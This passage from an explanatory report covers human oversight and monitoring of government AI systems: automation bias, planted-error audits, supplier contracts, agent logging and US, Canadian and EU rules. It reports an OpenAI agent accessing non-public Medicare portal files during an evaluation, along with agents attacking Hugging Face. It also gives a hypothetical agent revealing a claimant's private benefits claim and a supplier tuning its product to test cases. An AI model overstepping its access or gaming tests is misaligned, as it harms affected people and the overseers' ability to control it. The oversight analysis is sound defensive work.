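The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The study does show bias, then, but the 90 percent figure doesn't measure it. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an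 unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Most of these judges could not tell which of the algorithm's recommendations were wrong. They often disagreed with it, so excessive deference was not their main problem, and urging them to override it more would have made things worse. They also had little information, since they usually decided from a written report before speaking to anyone, and hearings tended to last less than five minutes. A caseworker who can phone an employer is better placed to notice errors.

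### What a 1 percent override rate can hide

The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the system is usually right or the officers rarely question it.

The payslip reader shows why. Suppose caseworkers check 10,000 figures in a month and correct 100, an override rate of 1 percent. Assume for now that every correction is right. Two very different situations fit that number:

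| | Reader wrong 1% of the time | Reader wrong 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 100 | 400 |
| Caught by caseworkers | 100 (all) | 100 (a quarter) |
| Left uncorrected | 0 | 300 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected catches if the office plants 40 errors | 40 | 10 |

The test in the last row can help distinguish between the explanations. The office slips 40 payslips with known wrong figures into the normal queue, and caseworkers catch 10. If planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, caseworkers catch about a quarter of errors, and the 100 corrections imply about 400 wrong figures. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 40 percent, which puts the AI reader's error rate between roughly 2.5 and 7 percent. Even that range rules out the explanation that caseworkers catch nearly all errors.

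The planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If the office plants absurd figures, such as monthly earnings of 4 million, caseworkers will catch nearly all of them, and the office will wrongly conclude that they catch nearly all real errors too. It is safer to copy mistakes the reader has actually made, such as taking weekly pay for monthly pay.

The calculation also has to allow for bad corrections. If 40 of the 100 overrides changed a figure that was right, caseworkers caught only 60 real errors. If they catch a quarter of all errors, there were 240 wrong figures, not 400. The office can estimate the number of bad corrections by having a second person check a sample of the overrides.

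### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Planted errors can also keep people alert. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this for overseers of automated decisions, though it gives no figure for how much detection improves. If an office planted errors in 40 payslips a month among 40 caseworkers, each person would see about one. That is enough to measure the team's performance but far too few to rate individuals, and staff who fear for their jobs may focus on spotting the planted errors. The office also has to remove every planted figure before it affects a payment.

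Another remedy is to have two people check each case. If each caseworker independently catches a quarter of errors, two together catch about 44 percent, which leaves 225 of the 400 errors uncorrected instead of 300. This gain depends on the two checks being independent. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither sees the other's decision and so cannot be influenced by it. But even in a parallel review, if both people start from the same plausible output on the screen, they may well miss the same error, and the office has doubled its labour costs for little benefit.

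Hiding the output until the caseworker has recorded her own figure avoids that problem. Some radiology clinics encourage doctors to work this way, and the EDPS says it can reduce automation bias. It doesn't eliminate the bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before seeing AI advice. Members of the general public then switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9 percent. For the benefits office, the bigger drawback is that reading every payslip unaided would cancel the time saved. The office could ask caseworkers to do this for one payslip in 20, chosen at random. With an error rate of 4 percent, those 500 payslips would contain about 20 wrong figures, which careful caseworkers should find.

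Explanations have a mixed record of helping people notice an AI system's errors. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse choices. It also cites some research in which explanations reduced overreliance and some in which they increased it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after the algorithm was explained to them.

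Explanations that include citations look more promising. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gave citations with its answers in court cases where the defendant never responded and a reviewer had to check the claimant's paperwork without hearing the other side. Reviewers who used it were 6.0 percent more accurate on average and spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement. The citations probably helped because reviewers could see where to look, whereas a general account of the model's reasoning mostly gives them something to agree with. For the payslip reader, this would mean showing the line with the pay period beside the monthly figure. However, the court study compared people with and without the tool, and better overall results do not show how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewers caught.

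Training seems to work best when people experience a system's failures directly. The EDPS cites research showing that such exposure during training can reduce automation bias. Timing probably matters too, because the International AI Safety Report says that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. A caseworker whose first 200 payslips are all correct learns to see checking as a waste of time. The office could include a dozen of the system's real mistakes in her first week.

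Caseload limits make strong intuitive sense, but few measurements support them. Checking 10,000 payslips for five minutes each takes about 833 hours a month. If the office sets aside only 260 hours, caseworkers have about 94 seconds per payslip, however well trained they are. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias, but it gives no figure for how many more errors people find when they have fewer cases.

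Putting overseers under more pressure doesn't seem to help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before their re-election votes, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

### Does oversight protect people, or mostly shift the blame?

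Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. He says the policies also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the results. He told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted by the Ford School, 2025). Green would rather put the burden on institutions than on individual reviewers.

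The EDPS shares much of this concern. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish: a human operator can take the blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver. If the cleaner's wrong earnings figure leads to a wrong payment, the record will show which caseworker confirmed it, but may not show that she had 94 seconds to do so.

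However, The Parliament Magazine article lists cases where oversight has worked. Child welfare experts in the UK corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, drivers have taken over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, and millions of people have spotted false statements by chatbots. The last example is weak, since nobody knows how many false statements the same people believed. The 10 percent of bail judges who improved on the algorithm are better evidence, because the researchers counted their mistakes as well as their successes. Government Communications says reviewers can be effective if they have relevant expertise, adequate time and the authority to challenge an output. These conditions are sensible, but most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had the authority and, presumably, the expertise.

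Green is therefore right about the usual arrangement, in which an agency adds a reviewer and assumes that she will catch the errors. The successes show that some people can do the job in some settings, but an agency can't tell in advance whether its own staff can. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, advised testing human oversight first and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. The Act now explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

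By that standard, an office whose caseworkers caught 10 of 40 planted errors should plan as though no one were checking the payslip reader, rather than treat the caseworkers' approval as a safeguard. It should fix how the system reads pay periods before asking caseworkers to check more carefully.

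## What can an agency see of a system it bought, or of an AI agent?

When an agency buys an AI system, the supplier usually keeps the model and its version history, and often the logs. The agency keeps the case records and learns how the cases turned out. To trace an error to its cause, someone has to combine the supplier's records with the agency's.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 payslips that reach the fictional benefits office each month show weekly pay. The payslip reader mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay on 20 of them. In September the supplier installs a new version, which makes the same mistake on 100. The supplier's dashboard shows that the new version is faster and still returns a plausible figure for nearly every payslip, but the supplier never learns what the claimants really earn. The office has the payslips, but its caseworkers catch only a quarter of the wrong figures, so their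 corrections rise from 5 a month to 25. Each caseworker makes one extra correction every two months, and nobody at the office knows that the software has changed.

If the office stored the version number beside each figure, an analyst could compare corrections under the two versions and see the fivefold rise within a month. The number takes up almost no space, but the supplier has to send it. The supplier may not know the number if it rents the underlying model from another company that updates the model without notice.

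### What an agency can learn from outside

An agency can test a system even if it cannot inspect its inner workings. The office could make up two payslips for the same cleaner, one showing 400 a week and the other about 1,733 a month. The reader should return the same monthly earnings for both. If it doesn't, the office has found an error, though not its cause. Such tests find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to check for.

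A private test set, which the office reruns after every update, covers more cases. Like an audit sample, it needs extra cases from small groups. If the set included 200 weekly payslips, the office could expect the system to misread about 4 of them before the update and about 20 after it.

The test set has to stay private because a supplier that knows the test cases can tune its product to them, perhaps without meaning to. This is harder when the system runs on the supplier's servers, since the office has to send the test payslips there. The office can still withhold the correct answers, mix the test payslips with ordinary ones, and replace some of the test payslips every few months.

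A fixed version makes results easier to compare because the software stays the same. But it preserves old faults and security holes, and suppliers eventually stop supporting old versions. A sensible compromise is to run both versions side by side for a month before switching. Suppose the old version misreads 20 payslips and the new one 100, and they make the same mistake on 15. The versions then disagree on 90 payslips, so staff can check those 90 instead of all 10,000. Staff will find that the old version was right on 85 and the new one on 5. They won't find the 15 that both versions misread, so the office still needs its random audit sample.

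### What the contract has to secure

Most of this depends on terms that the agency negotiates before it buys. US federal agencies have instructions from the White House budget director, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, usually known as M-25-22. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. The terms vary in strength:

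| What the agency needs | What M-25-22 provides |
|---|---|
| Regular evaluation of performance and risks, for instance every quarter or half-year | The contract must make this possible |
| Independent tests on data the agency has chosen | Agencies must use such data, and the supplier should not have access to it |
| Access and time for those tests | Suppliers must provide both, or may run the tests themselves under close watch |
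| A performance standard for new versions, or a return to the old version if the new one fails | Encouraged |
| Notice before the supplier adds AI features or components | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| The supplier's logs, and reports of incidents | No specific term |

The weaker terms matter most for the payslip reader. An agency cannot rerun its tests after every update if it doesn't know when the updates happen. If the office tests quarterly and the supplier installs the faulty version without notice the day after a test, the system could misread about 300 weekly payslips before the next test. The office can protect itself by running a small part of its test set every night, whether or not the supplier has announced an update.

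Vought's memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, though a word processor that people use mainly for its AI functions would probably be covered. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, but agencies must consider whether to require contractors to disclose it. For high-impact systems, contracts must also ensure compliance with M-25-21, which requires agencies to pause or stop using a system that falls short of the minimum practices, according to the National Law Review.

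Public buyers in the European Union can attach voluntary model contractual clauses to an AI contract. The clauses come in a full version for systems the AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter version for others. The full version includes terms on automatic logging, technical documentation and audits. Buyers must settle matters such as payment and liability elsewhere in the contract.

An audit right is of little use if the supplier has already deleted the records. The office should therefore agree with the supplier on what to record, how long to keep it, and who may see it. A duty to report incidents should also specify what counts as an incident, how quickly the supplier must report it, and to whom. If the duty covers only outages, the supplier has no reason to mention that its new version confuses weekly and monthly pay.

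### Logs, privacy and trade secrets

A complete log of the payslip reader would contain names, employers and wages, so it would duplicate the claimants' files on a server outside the agency. Vought tells agencies to let suppliers collect and keep government information only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. These are good rules, but a supplier that deletes every payslip overnight cannot later investigate why the reader misread one.

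The office can ease the conflict by splitting the log. It keeps the payslips, which it needs anyway, and gives each a random reference number. The supplier keeps only that number, the time, the software version and technical messages. If someone complains in November about a figure from September, the office can match the two records and send the supplier only that payslip.

Even with the name removed, a record of three part-time cleaning jobs in one small town may identify the claimant to anyone who knows her. Once its appeal and audit periods have passed, the office can delete the individual records and keep monthly counts by version and type of payslip for long-term comparisons. It should decide which counts it needs before deleting the records, because it cannot reconstruct any others afterwards.

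Logs can also create a security risk, since they may contain passwords or reveal how the office looks for fraud. The software should mask passwords before saving a log entry, and the office can limit who reads the logs and record each time someone opens them. People whose work is logged should not have permission to edit the log, since they could use it to hide their own mistakes.

Suppliers may not want an agency, or a competitor who later wins the contract, to see their training data or the instructions they give a language model. The office can discover that weekly payslips go wrong without seeing either. To find out why, it can have an independent auditor inspect the material in confidence and report the cause. Alternatively, the office can design tests for the supplier to run, much as Amsterdam ran the tests that Lighthouse Reports had designed. Under M-25-22, the results must then be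 detailed enough, where practicable, for someone to verify or reproduce them. Contracts also must not stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the memorandum doesn't give the same protection for publishing them.

### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through other software. Suppose the office asks one to confirm the cleaner's earnings. It opens a payroll website, emails one of her employers and enters 1,733 in her file. The figure is correct, but in the email the agent told the employer that she had claimed benefits, which she had kept private.

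An auditor who compared the figure with her payslip would count this case as a success. Audit samples, test sets and automatic graders have the same weakness if they cover only the final answer. To find the harmful step, someone needs a record of what the agent did to reach that answer.

That record should include each action and its time, the data the agent sent and received, the account and permission it used, and every system it changed. It should also include failed attempts. If the payroll website rejects a request and the agent looks for the same data elsewhere, the rejection may be the first sign of trouble. The agent's summary cannot replace this record, because the summary may leave out the email. It is safer to take the record from the software that carries out the actions and store it where the agent cannot change it.

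An agent's log can become too long for anyone to read. If the agent takes 40 actions per case, 10,000 cases a month produce 400,000 actions. Reading each for ten seconds would take about 1,100 hours. Rare mistakes also add up over a long series of actions. If 99.9 percent of actions are harmless and mistakes are independent, about 4 percent of cases, or almost 400 a month, contain at least one harmful action.

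The office therefore has to prevent some actions instead of spotting them afterwards. It can let the agent read the payroll website but not change it, require a caseworker's approval before any email leaves the office, and set an alarm for attempts to reach other systems. People can then read a random sample of cases from start to finish. They would still need to think about the permitted actions, since a permitted email to an employer may still do harm.

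Errors are harder to trace when an agency's agent deals with other organisations' agents. The Australian government commissioned a report on that problem from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the report offers a framework for managing risks when an organisation's agents interact with those of partners, customers, suppliers and unknown outsiders. If a claimant's agent sent documents to the benefits office's agent, for example, the office could log what arrived but not what the claimant had asked her agent to do. Two organisations would then have to compare their records to explain an error, and may have no contract requiring it.

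### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website where Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Services Australia had not bought or deployed the agent, so it had no contract that entitled it to logs or notice.

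OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. It saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Someone who checked only the agent's spending figures might have found nothing wrong with them.

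Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 (Canberra time) | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the non-public files | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
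| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a security weakness | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |

OpenAI found the incident in a review of old evaluation and training runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia because, it said, it wanted to establish the facts first. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian.

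Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee on 6 October that Services Australia might never have found out by itself. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with the help of its own models.

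Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. He said this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but the only evidence is the company's own account of one case.

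Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. The public still has no official answer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by several government bodies, including Services Australia itself, but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

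The proposed reporting duty is so far only a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The recommendation creates no new duty and has no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* puts it more strongly, reporting that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. Albanese said that national standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report in time are likely to get some protection from penalties, which is sensible if the government wants them to keep searching their old records.

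A 48-hour reporting deadline would have removed nearly all of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, when nobody had anything to report. To shorten that earlier period, OpenAI would have had to watch the agent while it was running, or Services Australia would have had to notice it on its own server.

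## Which rules oblige public bodies to monitor AI in use?

The central offices that oversee government administration in the United States and Canada have ordered federal agencies to monitor certain AI systems. The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty, which will apply to benefit systems from December 2027. None of these rules clearly requires the fictional benefits office to check claims that its model did not flag, although that is the only way to count the frauds the model misses.

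The American rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The Canadian rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal executive agencies | Most federal institutions | Suppliers and users of AI, public and private |
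| Which systems | "High-impact" AI, excluding fixed rules | Any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, including fixed rules | "High-risk" AI, generally excluding fixed rules |
| What they must watch | Performance, security, possible breaches of law, changes in the system or its use | Unintentional outcomes and compliance with the law | Users: operation, following the supplier's instructions. Suppliers: performance over the system's lifetime |
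| Who must look | Officials whom the agency chooses | The senior official in charge of the programme sets up the process | Trained overseers at the user, and the supplier |
| What must follow | Mitigation, or an end to use | No specific step in the monitoring clause | Suspension and a report if the system presents a risk |
| Who enforces it | OMB | Treasury Board | National authorities |

### The American memorandum

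M-25-21 covers federal executive agencies, including independent regulators. Its risk rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and none of it applies to national security systems. It does not cover the states, so it would not have applied to Michigan's unemployment agency. Even a federal agency could have run software like MiDAS without following M-25-21, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

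The monitoring duty applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that bind people legally or significantly affect their rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that several uses of AI in benefits offices, including fraud detection and decisions on continued eligibility, are high-impact. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

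Section 4(b) directs agencies to conduct testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", to find adverse effects on a system's performance and security, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. It also requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to its data or context of use.

Only the first of those sentences includes the words "where feasible", so an office that found testing infeasible would still need some way to notice the new payslip reader, the former warehouse workers' irregular wages and the change in how a partner's earnings count. When it finds a problem, it must apply "appropriate" mitigations.

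Other duties in the same section affect whether people notice errors. Agencies must train and periodically retrain the people who operate the system. They must provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They must give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and appeal, "when appropriate". They must also let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate", and take it into account.

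An agency can avoid some of these duties in two ways. The first is to call the system a pilot. Pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them and they are limited in scale and duration, though OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. The agency should let people opt in or out when possible and should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption is risky because a pilot is often the first time a system is used on real people. Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias in its welfare model by measuring results during a three-month pilot. Australia's Department of Human Services launched Robodebt without properly evaluating its pilots.

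The second is a waiver. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver with the reasons for it.

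An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must safely stop using the AI. The deadline was 3 April 2026, and some agencies paused or retired systems around then, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. But a high error rate does not by itself break the rule. If the benefits office monitored its model properly and found 550 wrong flags a month, it would have to mitigate the problem, and stop using the model only if proper mitigation were impossible.

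OMB enforces M-25-21 through periodic reviews, requests for information, and the list of AI uses that each agency must submit every year. The memorandum creates no rights for the public. The cleaner whose payment the office held up could appeal the decision under ordinary benefits law, but she could not use the memorandum to make the office monitor its model.

#### Does a caseworker's review take a system out of the rules?

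In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, interpreted "high-impact" AI narrowly. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that OPM told agencies an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Uses that help evaluate applicants would therefore probably be exempt from the extra duties for high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

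OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that agencies had too often treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. His argument is reasonable for software that drafts job descriptions. But a tool that summarises hundreds of CVs can influence who gets hired even if an official opens every file, because the official may overlook plausible errors for the same reasons caseworkers do. If the agency did not treat the tool as high-impact, section 4(b) would not require it to find out how often the official corrects the tool.

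OPM's guidance covers only hiring, and its argument would be weak if a benefits agency borrowed it on the grounds that caseworkers review every flagged claim. OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the fictional office holds payment as soon as the model flags a claim, before any caseworker has looked at it. The argument could not apply to the 9,400 unflagged claims, because nobody reviews them.

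### What OMB kept and dropped in 2025

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Biden administration. The two have much the same structure. Both require agencies to test high-stakes systems before use, monitor them afterwards and stop using those that don't comply. The main differences for monitoring are these:

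| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review during use | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Testing during use | Renewed real-world testing in each review | Testing, where feasible |
| Independent reviewer | Someone outside the system's development and operation takes part in each review | Someone outside its development reviews the impact assessment |
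| Discrimination | A separate duty to monitor and mitigate it | Part of the search for possible breaches of law |
| Notice of an adverse decision that used AI | Required | Not required |
| Pilots with real users | Covered | Exempt under conditions |

The loss of the yearly minimum for reviews matters most for spotting errors. Under M-25-21, an agency's impact assessment must still include a schedule for reassessing the system and a plan for doing so after significant modifications. But the agency chooses the schedule, so a review every three years could satisfy the wording. Even under the old minimum, if the benefits office launched its model in March, it could have waited until the following March for its first full review, unless it recognised the new payslip reader as a significant change.

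The loss of required notice also weakens appeals as a source of evidence. Under the earlier memorandum, agencies had to tell people about certain AI decisions, such as a denial of benefits. Agencies can still do so, but these rules no longer ensure that someone denied benefits will learn a model was involved. OMB had also required agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions, unless the AI was used only to detect fraud. The earlier memorandum named automation bias as a problem for staff training to address, while the new one mentions only managing risks.

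It is hard to know how many of these changes were deliberate. Friedler and Selbst (2025) note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and that some deleted passages may have seemed redundant. They find the continuity more striking than the cuts, given how far the two administrations disagreed on policy. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she has some interest in showing that it survived, but anyone can compare the shared passages.

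Friedler and Selbst think the cuts on discrimination were probably intended. The earlier memorandum told agencies to mitigate harmful bias even if it was not already illegal, whereas the new one mentions possible violations of civil rights law. President Trump has also rejected the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Friedler and Selbst say his position misstates current law. If an American agency found, as the UK's benefits department did, that non-nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged, it might still decide that there was no violation and nothing to mitigate.

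M-25-21 still appears to be in force and unamended. No title on OMB's July 2026 list of memoranda indicates an amendment or replacement. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to check that even free, open-source language models meet the memo's requirements before use.

### Canada's scheduled monitoring

The Canadian directive covers more kinds of software. It applies to any system, tool or statistical model that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The definition explicitly includes rule-based systems and systems that only assist a human decision-maker. The directive would therefore cover a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt if the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020. It excludes systems in test environments but has no general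 exemption for pilots that make decisions about real people.

The responsible person is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the head of the institution. Under section 6.3.2 of the April 2023 text, that person must develop processes to monitor the system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis". These processes are meant to guard against unintentional outcomes and to verify compliance with the programme's legislation and the directive.

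The second purpose would have mattered in Robodebt, where a check against social security law would have exposed the error. But officials who had already misread the law, or avoided reading it, could have done the check badly.

The clause requires officials to develop monitoring processes but sets no minimum frequency, sample size or error limit. It also does not specify what officials must do when they find errors, although one of the directive's expected results is that institutions reduce negative outcomes when they encounter them.

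Other duties in the directive make monitoring easier. Departments must document the system's decisions and publish information on how effective it is. If they buy proprietary software, they must obtain and keep every released version, and the government must retain the right to test it for audits, investigations and court cases. That would help the benefits office work out whether a new payslip reader had caused a rise in errors. Under the separate purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, American agencies need only consider requiring suppliers to give notice of new AI features.

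#### How duties rise with the level of impact

Before launch, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores the system and places it in one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, where any effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV is for decisions with very high impacts, which are often irreversible.

Qualified experts must review any system at Level II or above before launch, and Level IV systems need at least two reviewers. Required staff training ranges from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, where the department must be able to verify that staff have completed them. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department approves Level III systems, and the Treasury Board approves Level IV systems.

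Monitoring has no such scale, so the same requirement applies to a system that books appointments and to one that could permanently take away someone's income, as long as both make administrative decisions. Departments can monitor the second more closely, but the April 2023 text does not specify how much more.

Friedler and Selbst also point out that a department can trade one kind of risk against another, because answers about mitigation can lower the score. If good answers on privacy and consultation moved the benefits model from Level III to Level II, a person would no longer have to make the final decision, even though the model would be wrong just as often. However, the department has to publish the assessment, so outsiders can at least question the answers.

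The government has since amended the directive. In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for comments on its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and that November it proposed wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The amended version came out on 24 June 2025. It made senior officials more accountable and enhanced testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The gaps in the 2023 text may now be smaller, but that summary gives no new frequency or sample size.

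According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must also update older impact assessments when they change a system significantly, and they may need to add safeguards.

If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate that the Financial Administration Act allows. As in the United States, one part of government enforces the rules on another. This can work well when the central office has enough staff and is willing to act, but a claimant cannot start the process.

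### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties. The monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The fictional office's fraud model would probably count as high-risk because the office holds payments based on its scores, even though a fraud score is not quite an eligibility assessment.

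The payslip reader is a harder case. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, and the supplier is the first to assess whether its product qualifies. A supplier might argue that its software qualifies because it only copies a figure from a document, even though that figure determines how much money the cleaner gets.

Four articles cover monitoring and oversight:

- **Article 14** requires suppliers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system.
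- **Article 26** requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Users must monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Article 72** requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that users may provide.
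- **Article 73** requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

If an agency has reason to think that a system it uses presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority. This is the most specific instruction in any of the three regimes about what to do after finding a problem. But Article 26 leaves much of the method for finding problems to the supplier's instructions, which must describe necessary maintenance and how often to do it. If those instructions tell the office only to check that the software is running and to install updates, the office could follow them and still miss a fivefold rise in misread payslips.

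Monitoring by the payslip reader's supplier under Article 72 may not fill the gap, because the supplier depends on the office to send back corrected figures, and caseworkers miss most of the errors.

Keeping logs for six months is better than deleting results after three, as one Dutch municipal system does. But a tribunal could overturn a decision a year later, so an agency that wants to learn from appeals has to keep its records longer than the six-month minimum.

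A serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the benefits model wrongly flagged women more often than men, it might breach those obligations. No single caseworker would see the pattern, so the 15-day reporting period would not begin until someone compared how often the model wrongly flagged each group. The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents in September 2025.

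#### When the duties apply, and who enforces them

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force six days before that date and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Many benefit systems already in use may therefore run for years before these duties apply, unless the agency significantly changes their design.

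National market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules, and anyone can complain to them about a suspected breach. This gives claimants a route to a regulator outside the agency, which the American and Canadian rules don't. Fines for breaking the duties on suppliers and users can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so the benefits office might face a large penalty in one country and none in another.

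### Would the benefits office have to check unflagged claims?

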